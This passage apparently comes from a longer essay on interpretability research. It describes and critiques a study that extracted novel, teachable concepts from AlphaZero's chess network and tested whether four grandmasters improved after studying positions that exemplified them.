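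They therefore kept only candidate concepts that were new and could be taught to another network. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose different moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and checked whether it improved on others. To test whether it was new, they compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept directions that the AlphaZero set could express better.

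Four grandmasters then took part in a three-stage study. They first chose moves in positions that exemplified several concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that exemplified the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first.

The design avoids the human simulator in one respect, because the search for a concept doesn't use anyone's opinion of it. The test is also demanding, since the grandmasters had to apply what they had learned to new positions. But the study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on AlphaZero's moves without selected concepts. Some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from differences in difficulty between the sets of positions.

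The grandmasters also saw only moves, without a name or definition of the concept. They may have learned the property that v represents, or a related one that leads to the same moves. The method can therefore pass on something useful from the network without producing a readable description of it. Writing that description and testing it against the network's activations on new positions would be a separate step.
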